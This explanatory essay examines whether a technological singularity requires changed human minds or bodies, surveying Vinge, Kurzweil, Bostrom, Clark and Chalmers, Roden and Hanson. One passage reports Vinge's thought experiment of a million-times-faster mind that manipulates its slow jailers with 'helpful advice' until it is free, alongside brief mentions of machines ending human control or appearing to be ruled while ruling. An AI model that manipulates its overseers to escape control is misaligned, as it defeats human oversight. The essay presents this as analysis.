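# Does a technological singularity require biological or cognitive change in humans?

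## What a singularity is and what the question asks

A technological singularity is a break in history, caused by technology, after which human affairs no longer continue as before. Mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers have used the term since the 1950s, and they disagree about what makes the break. Some mean the speed of technical progress. Others mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds, whatever it is made of. The term can also mean a future that nobody can foresee, or a human life so different that present ideas about work, family and death no longer apply.

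The altered-mind view holds that technological change is a singularity only if it produces minds different in kind from present human minds. A stricter version, the human-change requirement, adds that these minds must belong to humans or their biological descendants. Under that requirement, a world run by superhuman machines would not count as a singularity if people stayed as they are. The cultural view opposes both, holding that changes in knowledge, institutions, values and habits could make our descendants incomprehensible to us even if human biology stayed the same.

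### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician and computing pioneer who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, prints the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's summary of his conversation with von Neumann and leaves open which of them chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam may have intended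 this exact meaning or just liked the phrase.

Just before the famous sentence, Ulam recalls von Neumann's fear that a later civilisation might care less about abstract science, and quotes him as saying, "The interests of humanity may change". The passage doesn't mention thinking machines or altered brains. Von Neumann was worried about a change in what people find worth their time, so the earliest known use of the word is fairly close to the cultural view. This is weak support for that view, because it rests on a few lines of reminiscence.

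In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good made the argument that later writers attached to the word "singularity". Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sets Good's passage beside Ulam's as an early statement of the same idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In his argument, machines overtake humans without humans themselves changing.

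Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, joined the two strands. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted both passages and remarked that von Neumann was apparently "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, the singularity occurs when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, whether in computers, in networks, or in people enhanced through interfaces or biology. His definition therefore allows the new intelligence to be human or artificial. Ten years earlier, in a magazine essay that Transpolitica quotes, he had written that it would matter little whether the work was "cast in silicon or DNA".

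The inventor Ray Kurzweil returned the focus to human life in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which describes a period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his forecast that by 2045 humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billion times by merging with the intelligence they have built. Kurzweil thus predicts that humans themselves will change, but this is less clearly part of his definition of a singularity, which refers to the pace and depth of change and to transformed lives, but not to brains.

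By 2026 some people in the AI industry had begun to describe the singularity as already happening. In July of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it was under way and described it as one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His claim makes sense without assuming any change in human genes or brains.

### Four criteria

Sandberg counts nine meanings of the term in the literature, among them infinite progress in finite time, which hardly anyone believes in. A simpler division is older. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen responded, and one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separated the concept into three claims:

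- **Verticality:** technical progress becomes so fast that its curve on a graph turns almost straight up.
- **Superintelligence:** minds far more capable than human ones come into existence.
- **Unpredictability:** people living before the event cannot know what the world after it will be like.

Extremely rapid progress, superhuman minds and unpredictability need not occur together. Suppose progress becomes extremely rapid and superhuman minds appear, but careful forecasters foresaw the result fairly well. Then either a singularity happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature, or there was no singularity. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one people should settle to avoid talking past one another.

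Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims held. It is a very strong claim because it implies that we cannot know what the later world will be like, not merely that we don't. He argued that the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, and that anyone who knew those values would know a good deal about where events were heading. *Event Horizon Thesis*, by the pseudonymous steven0461 (2012), gives an argument for Unpredictability, which is that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence too. That seems right for step-by-step prediction, but it does not rule out predicting outcomes, just as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves.

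In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) answered his critics by reducing the thesis to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This version is more modest than his essay, since neither point mentions speed and "less understandable" is much weaker than unknowable. Hanson complained in the same *Singularity* thread that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

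In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted singularity thinkers into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He observed that the schools' core claims support each other, but the strong versions tend to conflict. For instance, a forecaster who extends a smooth exponential curve past the arrival of superintelligence is predicting what the event-horizon school says can't be predicted.

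Bostrom's three claims leave out how people live, which is the subject of Ulam's sentence and Kurzweil's definition. A superintelligence that proved theorems in a laboratory and had no effect outside it would satisfy the second claim, while everyone else's life went on as usual. A fourth criterion, that human life is transformed, addresses this omission.

| Criterion | What has to happen | Must humans themselves change? |
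|---|---|---|
| Verticality | Technical progress becomes extremely fast | No. Machines could drive it, or unaltered people with better tools and larger numbers |
| Superintelligence | Minds far beyond the human range exist | No. Enhanced humans are one route and machines are another |
| Unpredictability | People beforehand cannot know what follows | No. The limit lies in present knowledge, whatever the source of the change |
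| Transformed human life | Human affairs stop continuing as before | Disputed. Lives must change, but perhaps not bodies or brains |

For Verticality the "no" has some mathematics behind it. Many of the growth models that Sandberg reviews build on a simple equation for the growth of knowledge,

X′(t) = g·X(t)^φ,

where X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Take a starting stock of 1 and a g of 0.02 per year. With φ equal to 1, knowledge doubles about every 35 years for ever. With φ equal to 2, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next takes twelve and a half, and the curve goes vertical in year 50.

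The economist Michael Kremer's model of world population has this squared form. More people produce more inventions, which make it possible to feed more people. The people in the model never become cleverer, but they grow in number and have more earlier work to build on. Real populations do not become infinite, and Sandberg treats the point at which the model's population does as a sign of an approaching change of regime, beyond which the model no longer applies. The model still shows that runaway technological growth does not logically require changed minds.

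Superintelligence is a less simple criterion because it requires a new kind of mind, but that mind need not be an altered human one. According to the entry on the singularity at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, an intelligence explosion could happen through machines or through people with computer-augmented brains or altered genes. That leaves transformed human life as the only criterion under which whether humans must change is still an open question.

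### Three questions in one

To ask whether a singularity requires human change can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The question may be whether the meaning of "singularity" includes a change in humans. The answer then depends on how people use the word and which definition is more useful, and fossils and brain scans do not settle it. Usage alone weighs against requiring human change, since neither Ulam's sentence nor Vinge's definition includes that requirement, and Good's argument does not depend on it. A defender of the requirement can still reply that only a change that meets this stricter definition deserves so dramatic a name.

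The question may instead be a factual one about whether technology could break the continuity of human affairs without changing human bodies or brains. Two people can agree on the answer and still disagree about whether to call the event a singularity. Relevant evidence includes past upheavals and the performance of machines that surpass unchanged humans. Some writers hold that a break of this kind has already happened.

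The question may instead be whether our descendants would have to differ from us biologically before we found them incomprehensible. The answer depends largely on whether "incomprehensible" means that we cannot predict them, that nobody could explain them to us, or that we cannot imagine being them.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who thinks a singularity must by definition involve human change can accept that machines might upend every institution on Earth without calling the result a singularity. Another person may think the definition requires no change in humans, yet doubt that culture alone could make our great-grandchildren incomprehensible to us.

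### Biological, cognitive and cultural change

"Human change" can mean biological, cognitive or cultural change. Biological change is change in human genes, bodies or brain structure through evolution or engineering. One example is a gene edit in an embryo, which the person who grows from the embryo may pass on to their children. Cognitive change, such as learning to read, is change in how people perceive, remember or reason, whatever its cause. Cultural change is change in the knowledge, institutions, values and habits that people learn from one another, as when people begin to choose their own spouses in a place where parents used to choose for them.

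Learning to read belongs under more than one of these headings. Its cause is cultural, because people had to invent writing and have to teach it. Its effect is cognitive, since a practised reader recognises a printed word at a glance. It also changes the brain physically, strengthening some connections and weakening others. But it does not change the genes, and a reader's children have to learn to read from scratch, so the rewiring that ordinary learning causes does not count as biological change. If it did, the human-change requirement would be trivial, because any lesson that a pupil remembers alters the brain and would satisfy it.

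The broader altered-mind view requires minds different in kind but does not say that biology must produce them. If culture could change thinking deeply enough, both camps would be right about the same event, because culture would have caused the altered minds. Experiments that test how far culture changes perception and reasoning therefore bear on both views.

Tools make the boundary harder to draw. Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean raising human mental performance through tools, networks, brain interfaces or biology, and he included ordinary equipment. He guessed in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. With the workstation switched off, that person still has the same genes and much the same brain. Whether a mind has changed depends on whether one counts the person alone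 or the person together with the machine.

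## The argument that a singularity needs changed minds

After quoting Ulam's recollection of von Neumann, Vinge added, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhuman minds, he thought, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Cheap energy and excellent medicine might arrive, but history would go on much as before unless something on Earth could think better than people do now.

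Neither Vinge nor the writers who followed him set the argument out in steps. Put together from several of their essays, it goes roughly like this:

1. Minds make all technology.
2. Since modern humans appeared, human minds have been the most powerful on Earth, and their upper limit has not risen.
3. So every past upheaval, including farming and industry, took place under the same limit.
4. Changes under a fixed limit differ from one another only in degree, while minds above the limit would bring a change in kind.
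5. A singularity is a change in kind.
6. So technology produces a singularity only if it produces minds above the limit.

The human-change requirement needs a further premise, which is that human history breaks only if human minds change.

Whether a singularity is a change in kind depends on how the term is defined, and not everyone defines it that way. Altman describes a smooth exponential curve, which has no such change. The claim that changes under a fixed limit differ only in degree is more substantial, and anyone who holds the cultural view has to reject it.

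### Stent's golden age

Vinge took his picture of unabsorbed riches from *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress was about to end. Two Caltech professors, Richard Dickerson and Max Delbrück, explained his reasoning in side-by-side reviews of the book. In Stent's account, people who grow up in hardship acquire a strong drive to control the world around them, which he called the will to power. This drive produces science and industry, which bring security. Parents in secure societies pass less of the drive on to their children, so progress removes its own cause.

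Stent also thought the sciences were running out of material. Chemistry and biology would soon have no deep problems left, and physics was becoming too expensive. Mathematics had no end, but human brains might not be suited to the rest of it. The golden age would come next, a comfortable and idle life that Stent compared to life in Polynesia, with a few driven people keeping the economy going. He saw the hippies of Berkeley as its forerunners.

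Vinge noted that Stent himself named transhuman intelligence as a sufficient condition for upsetting this forecast. But Vinge's argument requires it to be a necessary condition, and something else could also prevent the golden age.

Dickerson offered a counterexample that Stent had overlooked, the Neolithic Revolution, when people in the Middle East took up farming around 9000 BC. Dickerson imagined a scholar of hunting at the time, appalled to see the young pen up their prey and waste their new leisure. The scholar would have been wrong, because the food surplus supported full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing followed. Dickerson attributed this to humans' long-standing curiosity, not to a new kind of mind. But these changes took thousands of years, so Vinge could answer that wealth is harder to absorb when it arrives within a few decades.

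If Stent was right after all, the arts and sciences would end in the golden age. Delbrück described its people as "a race without will to power", free from toil and with "a great deal of synthetic happiness". Such a change is close to what von Neumann feared when he told Ulam that the interests of humanity might change. Vinge used the golden age as his example of a future without a singularity, but human affairs would hardly continue as before in it.

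### Animals, people and a very fast dog

Vinge also argued from an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine the result of an action before trying it, such as whether a branch will hold their weight. Vinge thought this let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. If machines ran such simulations much faster still, the result would be a period "as radically different from our human past" as humans are from the lower animals.

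Taken literally, this is an argument about speed, but later in the same essay Vinge denied that speed is enough. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would also involve better thinking, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce a human kind of insight. He clearly expected that it would not, unless someone first rewired the dog's mind.

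The analogy and the dog example are compatible if the important step from animals to humans was the ability to imagine outcomes at all, and the gain in speed followed from it. But the dog is a poor guide to the human case. Dogs pass on very little of what they learn, so a thousand years of dog life is mostly the same few years repeated. People invented both printing and calculus within a thousand years, with no rewiring of their brains, so faster human minds would produce much that faster dog minds would not.

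They would also be hard to control. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calculated how a much faster mind would experience time in an introduction to the subject that a blogger reposted in 2010. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would live through a year in 31 seconds, and through the time from Socrates to the present in under 22 hours. Vinge imagined being a prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did. He was sure that over some years of his own time he could offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

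So even a weakly superhuman mind, which thinks as people do, might end human control of events. This poses a difficulty for the altered-mind view, according to which a singularity requires minds different in kind. Its defenders can answer that a millionfold difference in degree amounts to a difference in kind. But then defenders of the cultural view can say the same about ten thousand years of accumulated knowledge.

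At the end of his essay, Vinge described strong superhumanity in more detail. Such minds would share thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He argued that our ideas of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds" with only slow links between them. For instance, a promise binds the person who made it, and a court punishes the person who broke the law. If two people could merge temporarily, it would be unclear afterwards who owed what to whom.

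This is probably Vinge's best argument, because ordinary life depends on each person remaining one person, and only a change in minds could end that. Courts and promises have survived every previous invention partly for this reason. Still, the argument shows only that changed minds would be enough for a break in human affairs, while the altered-mind view is that they are necessary.

He also wrote that a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live for ever, because after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. By this reasoning, even a cure for ageing would achieve less than people hope unless the capacity of minds also grew.

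### The limit on minds

The Singularity Institute put more emphasis on the limit of human intelligence itself. *The Singularity Institute* (2004), a blog post, quotes the institute's description of its work, in which it expects humanity to surpass "the upper limit on intelligence" that has held since our species arose. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that humans have reigned for a hundred thousand years and that human brains produced all social and technological progress in that time. Ordinarily, influence runs only from minds to technology. If technology could also improve minds, the feedback that Good described for machines could involve people too. Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their new intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

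According to the institute's introduction, "one mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level" would be enough for a singularity, and neither the feedback nor speed is what makes the event one. This is the purest form of the altered-mind view, and it applies whether the mind belongs to a person or a machine.

The history of the limit can also count against the argument. If the best human minds have been equally powerful for a hundred thousand years, a change in their power cannot explain why technology hardly advanced for most of that time but has advanced so fast since 1800. Something else must explain it, such as larger populations or the growing store of knowledge, so what minds can achieve evidently depends on a great deal besides their raw power. It is an open question how far these other factors could advance technology while the limit stays where it is.

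The institute conceded part of this in its introduction, which says that nothing has changed in the human brain since the fifteenth century, yet people of that century could not have foreseen the twentieth. A future can therefore be unpredictable without any change in minds. The institute replies that the rise of modern humans opened a much larger gap, on the far side of which are "not failed predictions, but no predictions at all". Apes, for example, made no forecasts about human civilisation.

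The comparison with apes is weaker than it looks because, as far as anyone knows, apes make no forecasts about the distant future, even one that contains only apes. Their lack of forecasts is evidence about their abilities, but it is little evidence about the size of the gap. People do make forecasts about superhuman minds, and some of those forecasts may turn out to be right.

### Kurzweil's merger

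Kurzweil thought the change would happen largely inside people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, after which there would be no distinction between human and machine.

His way of dating it shows how much he cares about minds as opposed to machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page by a research group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and that the world would spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. The computing power that the world adds each year would then be

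(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.

Kurzweil estimated that 10²⁶ is also the combined capacity of all living human brains. So in the early 2030s people would be building the equivalent of all human brainpower every year, but he said that this would not be the singularity. He set the date at 2045, when the yearly addition would be a billion times larger. The archived Wikipedia article *Technological singularity* quotes his reason, which was that the earlier advances do "not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence".

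AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be profoundly disruptive. The objection seems right if the date is a prediction about disruption, since nothing in the calculation shows why a billion should be the threshold. It is weaker if Kurzweil was deciding what counts as a singularity, because he was then applying a version of the altered-mind view, in which new computing power does not count as a singularity until it makes our own intelligence much greater.

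The argument depends on whose intelligence counts as "ours". Kurzweil claimed that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he reasoned that machine intelligence comes entirely out of a civilisation of humans and machines, and he expected its designers to base it at least partly on the human brain. If machines are human, any superhuman machine is a change in humanity, so requiring human change rules nothing out. The requirement matters only if "human" means something narrower, such as ourselves and our biological descendants.

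Kurzweil has used more than one criterion for the singularity. The website for *The Singularity Is Near* says it will come when technical progress is too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow, and machines could bring that about on their own. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his definition had changed to involve human brains. Tiny devices would link the brain to layers of artificial neurons in remote computers, giving people millions of times their biological computing power. He writes that this "is what I mean by the Singularity".

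### From changed minds to changed human minds

None of the argument's six steps depends on whose minds pass the limit. In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four ways technology might create superhuman intelligence, and their effects on people differ considerably.

Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent without changing human bodies or brains. Vinge thought that people might then go extinct, or might survive and be treated kindly, perhaps while appearing to be the machines' masters. Human minds need not change in either case, so a definition that requires such change would not count either one as a singularity. This is a strange conclusion about a world in which machines have killed everyone. A defender of the requirement can reply that an asteroid could also kill everyone, and nobody would call the impact a singularity, because it would end humanity without transforming it.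 This reply works for extinction, but not for a world in which people survive and no longer decide anything important.

Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect, which would be the clearest case of human change. If the improvement is genetic, children can inherit it.

Vinge suggested that interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that their users would count as superhumanly intelligent. Whether this changes human brains depends on the interface. He thought that even 100 bits per second directly into the brain would help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. He doubted that a grid of electrodes added to an adult brain could do much more. More boldly, he suggested putting the grid in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, starting with animals, so that the brain would develop around it. Such a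 brain would differ physically from any now living. But Vinge's wording also allows for a very good screen and keyboard, which would require no change to the brain.

Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Whether human minds would have changed in this case is hard to say. Each user would have the same brain as before and might not notice anything. The users would be parts of the new mind, somewhat as neurons are parts of a brain, but a neuron does not become intelligent by belonging to an intelligent brain. Vinge's early example was Usenet, an online discussion system whose "group mind" helped administrators keep complicated computers running. In his notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, he called humans plus the cloud "evidence of radical intellectual change" in human culture, and added that the human side can't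 grow beyond a few billion people while the machine side can. As the machines' share grows, the case becomes more like that of the superhuman computer.

Of Vinge's four routes to the singularity, one plainly changes people, one plainly does not, and two depend on details. Vinge did hope that people would change. When he described our most extravagant wishes, he put first that "humans themselves would become their own successors". But that is a wish about how the singularity should go, not part of its definition.

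Anyone who thinks a singularity requires human change therefore has to argue for the extra premise. The obvious argument is that a break in human history must happen to humans. But an event can happen to people without changing their bodies or brains, as when their country is conquered. If machines took over every government, that would also happen to humans, and it would belong in any history of humanity.

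A better argument is that human affairs have a core that depends on human minds and ends only when those minds change. If people keep the minds they have, they will presumably still fall in love, envy their neighbours and grieve for their parents, whoever runs the economy. We could recognise them as we recognise the subjects of an ancient empire. How large this core is, and whether culture can alter it, are empirical questions.

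The defender can also say that the debate is about our descendants, and that machines are not our descendants. But the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kurzweil quotes, called future robots "children of our minds" that would share our goals and values. Someone who rejects this has to explain why inheriting genes makes something a descendant but inheriting knowledge and values does not. A computer emulation of a particular person's brain would be even harder to classify, because it would have that person's memories but none of their cells.

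Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts of living through a singularity raise another difficulty. Kurzweil said the changes would appear to "rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people without enhancements. In his 2024 book, he wrote that those who merge with the technology will improve their thinking quickly enough to adapt. Vinge similarly wrote in his talk notes that many enthusiasts find intelligence amplification comforting because, to someone becoming steadily smarter, the singularity might be as easy to follow as earlier technological revolutions.

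If that is right, human change would soften the break for the people who changed, and the break would be sharpest for those who stayed as they were. A defender of the argument can reply that we should compare present people with their remote descendants, however smooth each step between them felt. That is reasonable, but a long series of cultural changes could also feel smooth to the people living through it and end somewhere very strange.

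### Tools and minds

This argument assumes that we can distinguish a changed mind from an unchanged one that has better equipment. Vinge concluded from his example of a PhD with a workstation that every improvement in our ability to find information and pass it on is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made this idea more exact in *The Extended Mind* (1998). One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about one second. Rotating it on the screen by pressing a button takes about a third of that, including the time to choose the button. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the computer does. Most people would say that this player is thinking, but the implant does the same job as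 the button, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the head.

Their best-known example is a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. A woman called Inga wants to see the same exhibition, remembers the address, and goes. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argued that we should say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. Unlike a book in a distant library, it is always with him and easy to consult, and he trusts what it says without checking.

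Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa rejected this in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001). They mainly objected that a close causal connection to a mind does not make something part of the mind. The metal strip in a thermostat bends in response to the air in the room, but only the strip bends. They also argued that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on what they stand for, while thoughts have meaning without any such agreement. A notebook also does not behave like human memory. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and notebooks show no such pattern.

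The objection about memory is the weakest of these. If we met creatures who remembered the middle of a list as well as the ends, we would still say they remembered the list. The central objection is stronger, because Clark and Chalmers need some way to keep everything a person uses from counting as part of the mind. Their conditions on access and trust roughly do this, but they can be met to different degrees, so it will often be unclear where a mind ends.

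In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark compared the fear that AI will make people stupid with the complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory. He argued that building thinking systems out of brains and outside resources is what humans do. As an example, he cited human Go players, who began to make more original moves after programs had surpassed them. He also warned that people will have to learn when to trust what an AI tells them. This warning suggests that a chatbot is a less convincing part of the mind than Otto's notebook. Otto wrote the entries himself and accepted them at the time, whereas a chatbot's user may be seeing a claim for the first time and has reason to check it.

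The extended mind creates a dilemma for the altered-mind view. If tools can be parts of minds, the upper limit on minds has risen many times, with writing, written arithmetic and the computer, so past upheavals did not all take place under the same limit. Changed minds would be nothing new, and culture would have produced most of them. If tools are never parts of minds, the limit has held, as the argument requires. But then a person with a superb external interface has an unchanged mind, however much that person can do, while someone who gets the same help from an implant may count as changed because of where the device sits.

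The defender might instead ask what a person can do when the equipment is off. Otto cannot find the museum without his notebook, and Vinge's PhD without the workstation can do no more than any other PhD. But many implants would also fail this test, since switching them off would leave much the same brain as before. Genetic changes would pass, and so, perhaps, would Vinge's embryo, whose brain would have grown up around the device and might never work normally without it. The test therefore excludes the workstation, but also much of what people mean by merging with machines.

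It also matters which part of the mind changes. In his 2010 notes, Vinge paraphrased the writer David Brin's idea of computers as a new outer layer of the brain. The computers would supply the processing power, and the organic part would go on wanting things and setting goals, which people have always been good at. A person like that would reason far better than anyone now alive but might want exactly what people want today. They would meet the altered-mind view's requirement of greater intelligence, yet could be easier for us to understand than an unaltered human with very unfamiliar values.

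### Roden's disconnection thesis

The philosopher David Roden avoids the question of where a mind ends. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he asks what would make one of our successors posthuman, and he answers with the disconnection thesis, which he states without mentioning any particular change to bodies or brains. He begins with what he calls the wide human, a system that includes biological people and their cultures, languages, institutions and tools. A mobile phone belongs to this system because it has a use in human life, and a person with a mobile phone belongs to it too.

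On Roden's definition, something posthuman must descend from the wide human system, in the broad sense that people or their technology helped produce it. Technical change must also have made it, or something it descends from, able to live and act outside that system. A feral dog is a rough comparison, because its ancestors depended on human households but it now finds its own food and has its own purposes.

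Roden's test and the human-change requirement can give opposite answers about the same case:

| Case | Have human bodies or brains changed? | Posthuman by Roden's test? |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman computer that depends on its owners and works for them | No | No |
| A superhuman computer that maintains and copies itself without people | No | Yes |
| People with powerful brain implants who live and work among everyone else | Yes | No |
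| Genetically altered people whose new abilities let them live wholly outside human society and its technology | Yes | Yes |

Independence is probably a better guide than bodily change to whether humans are still in charge. It also lets Roden treat Otto's notebook and a brain implant alike, since both are part of the human system. But it is not a good definition of a singularity. A rather stupid machine that copied itself on the Moon and needed nothing from us could be posthuman, yet human affairs might go on much as before. A superhuman computer that still depended on its owners would not be posthuman, even if its inventions overturned every economy on Earth.

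Roden's definition does not directly support the cultural view, because culture is part of the wide human system from the start. People who became incomprehensible to us through new customs and beliefs alone would still belong to that system, since Roden's test concerns what a being depends on, not whether anyone can understand it.

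## The argument that culture alone could make descendants incomprehensible

In 2023 Robin Hanson, the economist who ran the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, made a short argument for something close to the cultural view. ChatGPT had recently alarmed many people, and some wanted a pause in AI development until somebody found a way to hold AIs to human values. Hanson answered that nobody has a way to hold future humans to our values either. He had three premises:

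1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in great detail.
2. Over the last hundred thousand years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within about a century.

He concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, with or without AI. None of his premises is about genes or brains. He thinks one lifetime is long enough to notice the change, even at today's pace. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that old people find the world has changed "even apparently in its deepest values".

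### How much change, and how soon

At fifty times today's pace, 20 years would hold as much change as 1,000 years do now. Hanson also wrote of a world that fits a thousand years of change into a decade, which would require a hundred times today's pace. That is consistent with his phrase "more than fiftyfold", but it is double the figure he gave.

The pace would presumably climb and not jump. Suppose it grows by a steady percentage each year and reaches fifty times today's level after a century. The change over the whole century, counted in years at today's pace, would then be

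∫₀¹⁰⁰ 50^(t/100) dt = 100 × (50 − 1) ÷ ln 50 ≈ 1,250 years.

Someone born at the start would see about 560 years' worth of change by the age of 80 and another 690 years' worth by 100. Hanson therefore thought that people might live to see, and come into conflict with, descendants who were unlike them and more powerful.

Change at fifty times today's pace probably could not last long. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, game designer Frank Lantz's condensed paraphrase of debates that Hanson recorded with his critics, Hanson puts the economy's present doubling time at roughly 15 years. At fifty times that pace, the economy would double about every three and a half months and be some 10²⁰ times larger after 20 years. It's hard to see how one planet could support this. But even five years at that pace would bring as much change as 250 years at today's.

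Hanson's own later work is a bigger problem for the third premise. In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson explains that in standard models of growth, innovation stops when population declines, and that he expects population to decline because cultures have stopped favouring children. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a summary of his position, predicts that innovation will stop in around 50 to 100 years. The 2023 argument requires change to be fifty times faster at about that time. Both forecasts can be right only if something other than people does the inventing. If AI systems take over enough of that work, innovation can speed up while the population shrinks.

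Hanson blames the decline on a loss of cultural variety. By his account, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures around 1700. A village that adopted a harmful custom soon suffered for it and was absorbed by its neighbours. Nation-building then reduced these cultures to one or two hundred, and over the last century the world's elites have come to share a single culture. Without many rival cultures and harsh penalties for mistakes, he argues, customs drift in directions that don't help anyone survive.

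This gives reasons both to doubt and to expect that we could understand our descendants. A culture that drifts without penalty could move further from anything we would recognise as sensible. But Hanson expects our civilisation to fall as a result, and to be replaced by ones built by groups such as the descendants of today's Amish and Haredi Jews. Those people would have very different values from a secular economist's, but anyone can talk to their ancestors today.

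### Speed and distance

If Hanson is wrong about the third premise, very different descendants will still come, only later. The first premise matters more because it concerns how much culture can change people. If human nature allows only a limited range of ways to live, faster change will just make people switch between those ways more quickly.

Hanson has given evidence for and against this argument. In another 2023 essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in Quillette, he wrote that "in humans, cultural evolution now dominates DNA evolution", and that people have inherited most of what shapes their behaviour through culture for at least ten thousand years. Like Moravec, he also counted future AIs as our descendants, but AIs are not evidence of what culture alone could do to people.

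Hanson's *Staying Like Foragers* (2026) gives biology a larger role. It argues that foragers lived in small egalitarian bands that settled matters by talking, and that farming then forced people to accept hierarchy and obedience. Since the industrial revolution, it says, wealth has relaxed that pressure, and people have drifted back towards forager attitudes, which come more naturally to them because of their DNA. Hanson asked three language models to list a hundred cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to score which way each change went. Of the changes in the last century that the models could classify, 89% went towards forager ways. The shares were 59% and 65% for the two centuries before that, and 37% for 1400 to 1726.

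This test is weak evidence because the models chose the changes as well as scoring them, and they may have learned the theory from Hanson's own blog. But if the theory is even partly right, cultural changes do not simply add up to greater distance from the past. People today would be closer in some of their values to foragers of 20,000 years ago than to farmers of 500 years ago, and a thousand years' worth of change could leave a culture near where it began. Biology would set a default to which culture returns when nothing pushes it away, which would weaken the argument that culture alone could make our descendants incomprehensible.

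### Whether a core of values survives

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked Hanson whether human values had changed that much. In Lantz's paraphrase, she argues that instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else, change a great deal, while a set of core values, such as experiencing happiness, has changed little. She doesn't mind if her tastes in food change, but she wants there to be food she likes. She also suspects that human biology limits the values people can have, whereas an AI could have any values at all.

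Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also doubted that people know which of their values are core. Someone may not know whether they want money in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make money. Values also come at different levels of abstraction. A person might not mind losing a favourite song as long as hip hop survives, or losing hip hop as long as music survives, or even losing music if people still have something difficult and expressive to be good at. Hanson could find no principle for deciding at which level to stop.

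A value abstract enough to survive any cultural change may be too abstract to help us understand our descendants. If they still have music, we know something about how they spend their time. But if all that survives is a liking for difficult and expressive activities, Grace is still right that a core has lasted, though we learn almost nothing about them from it.

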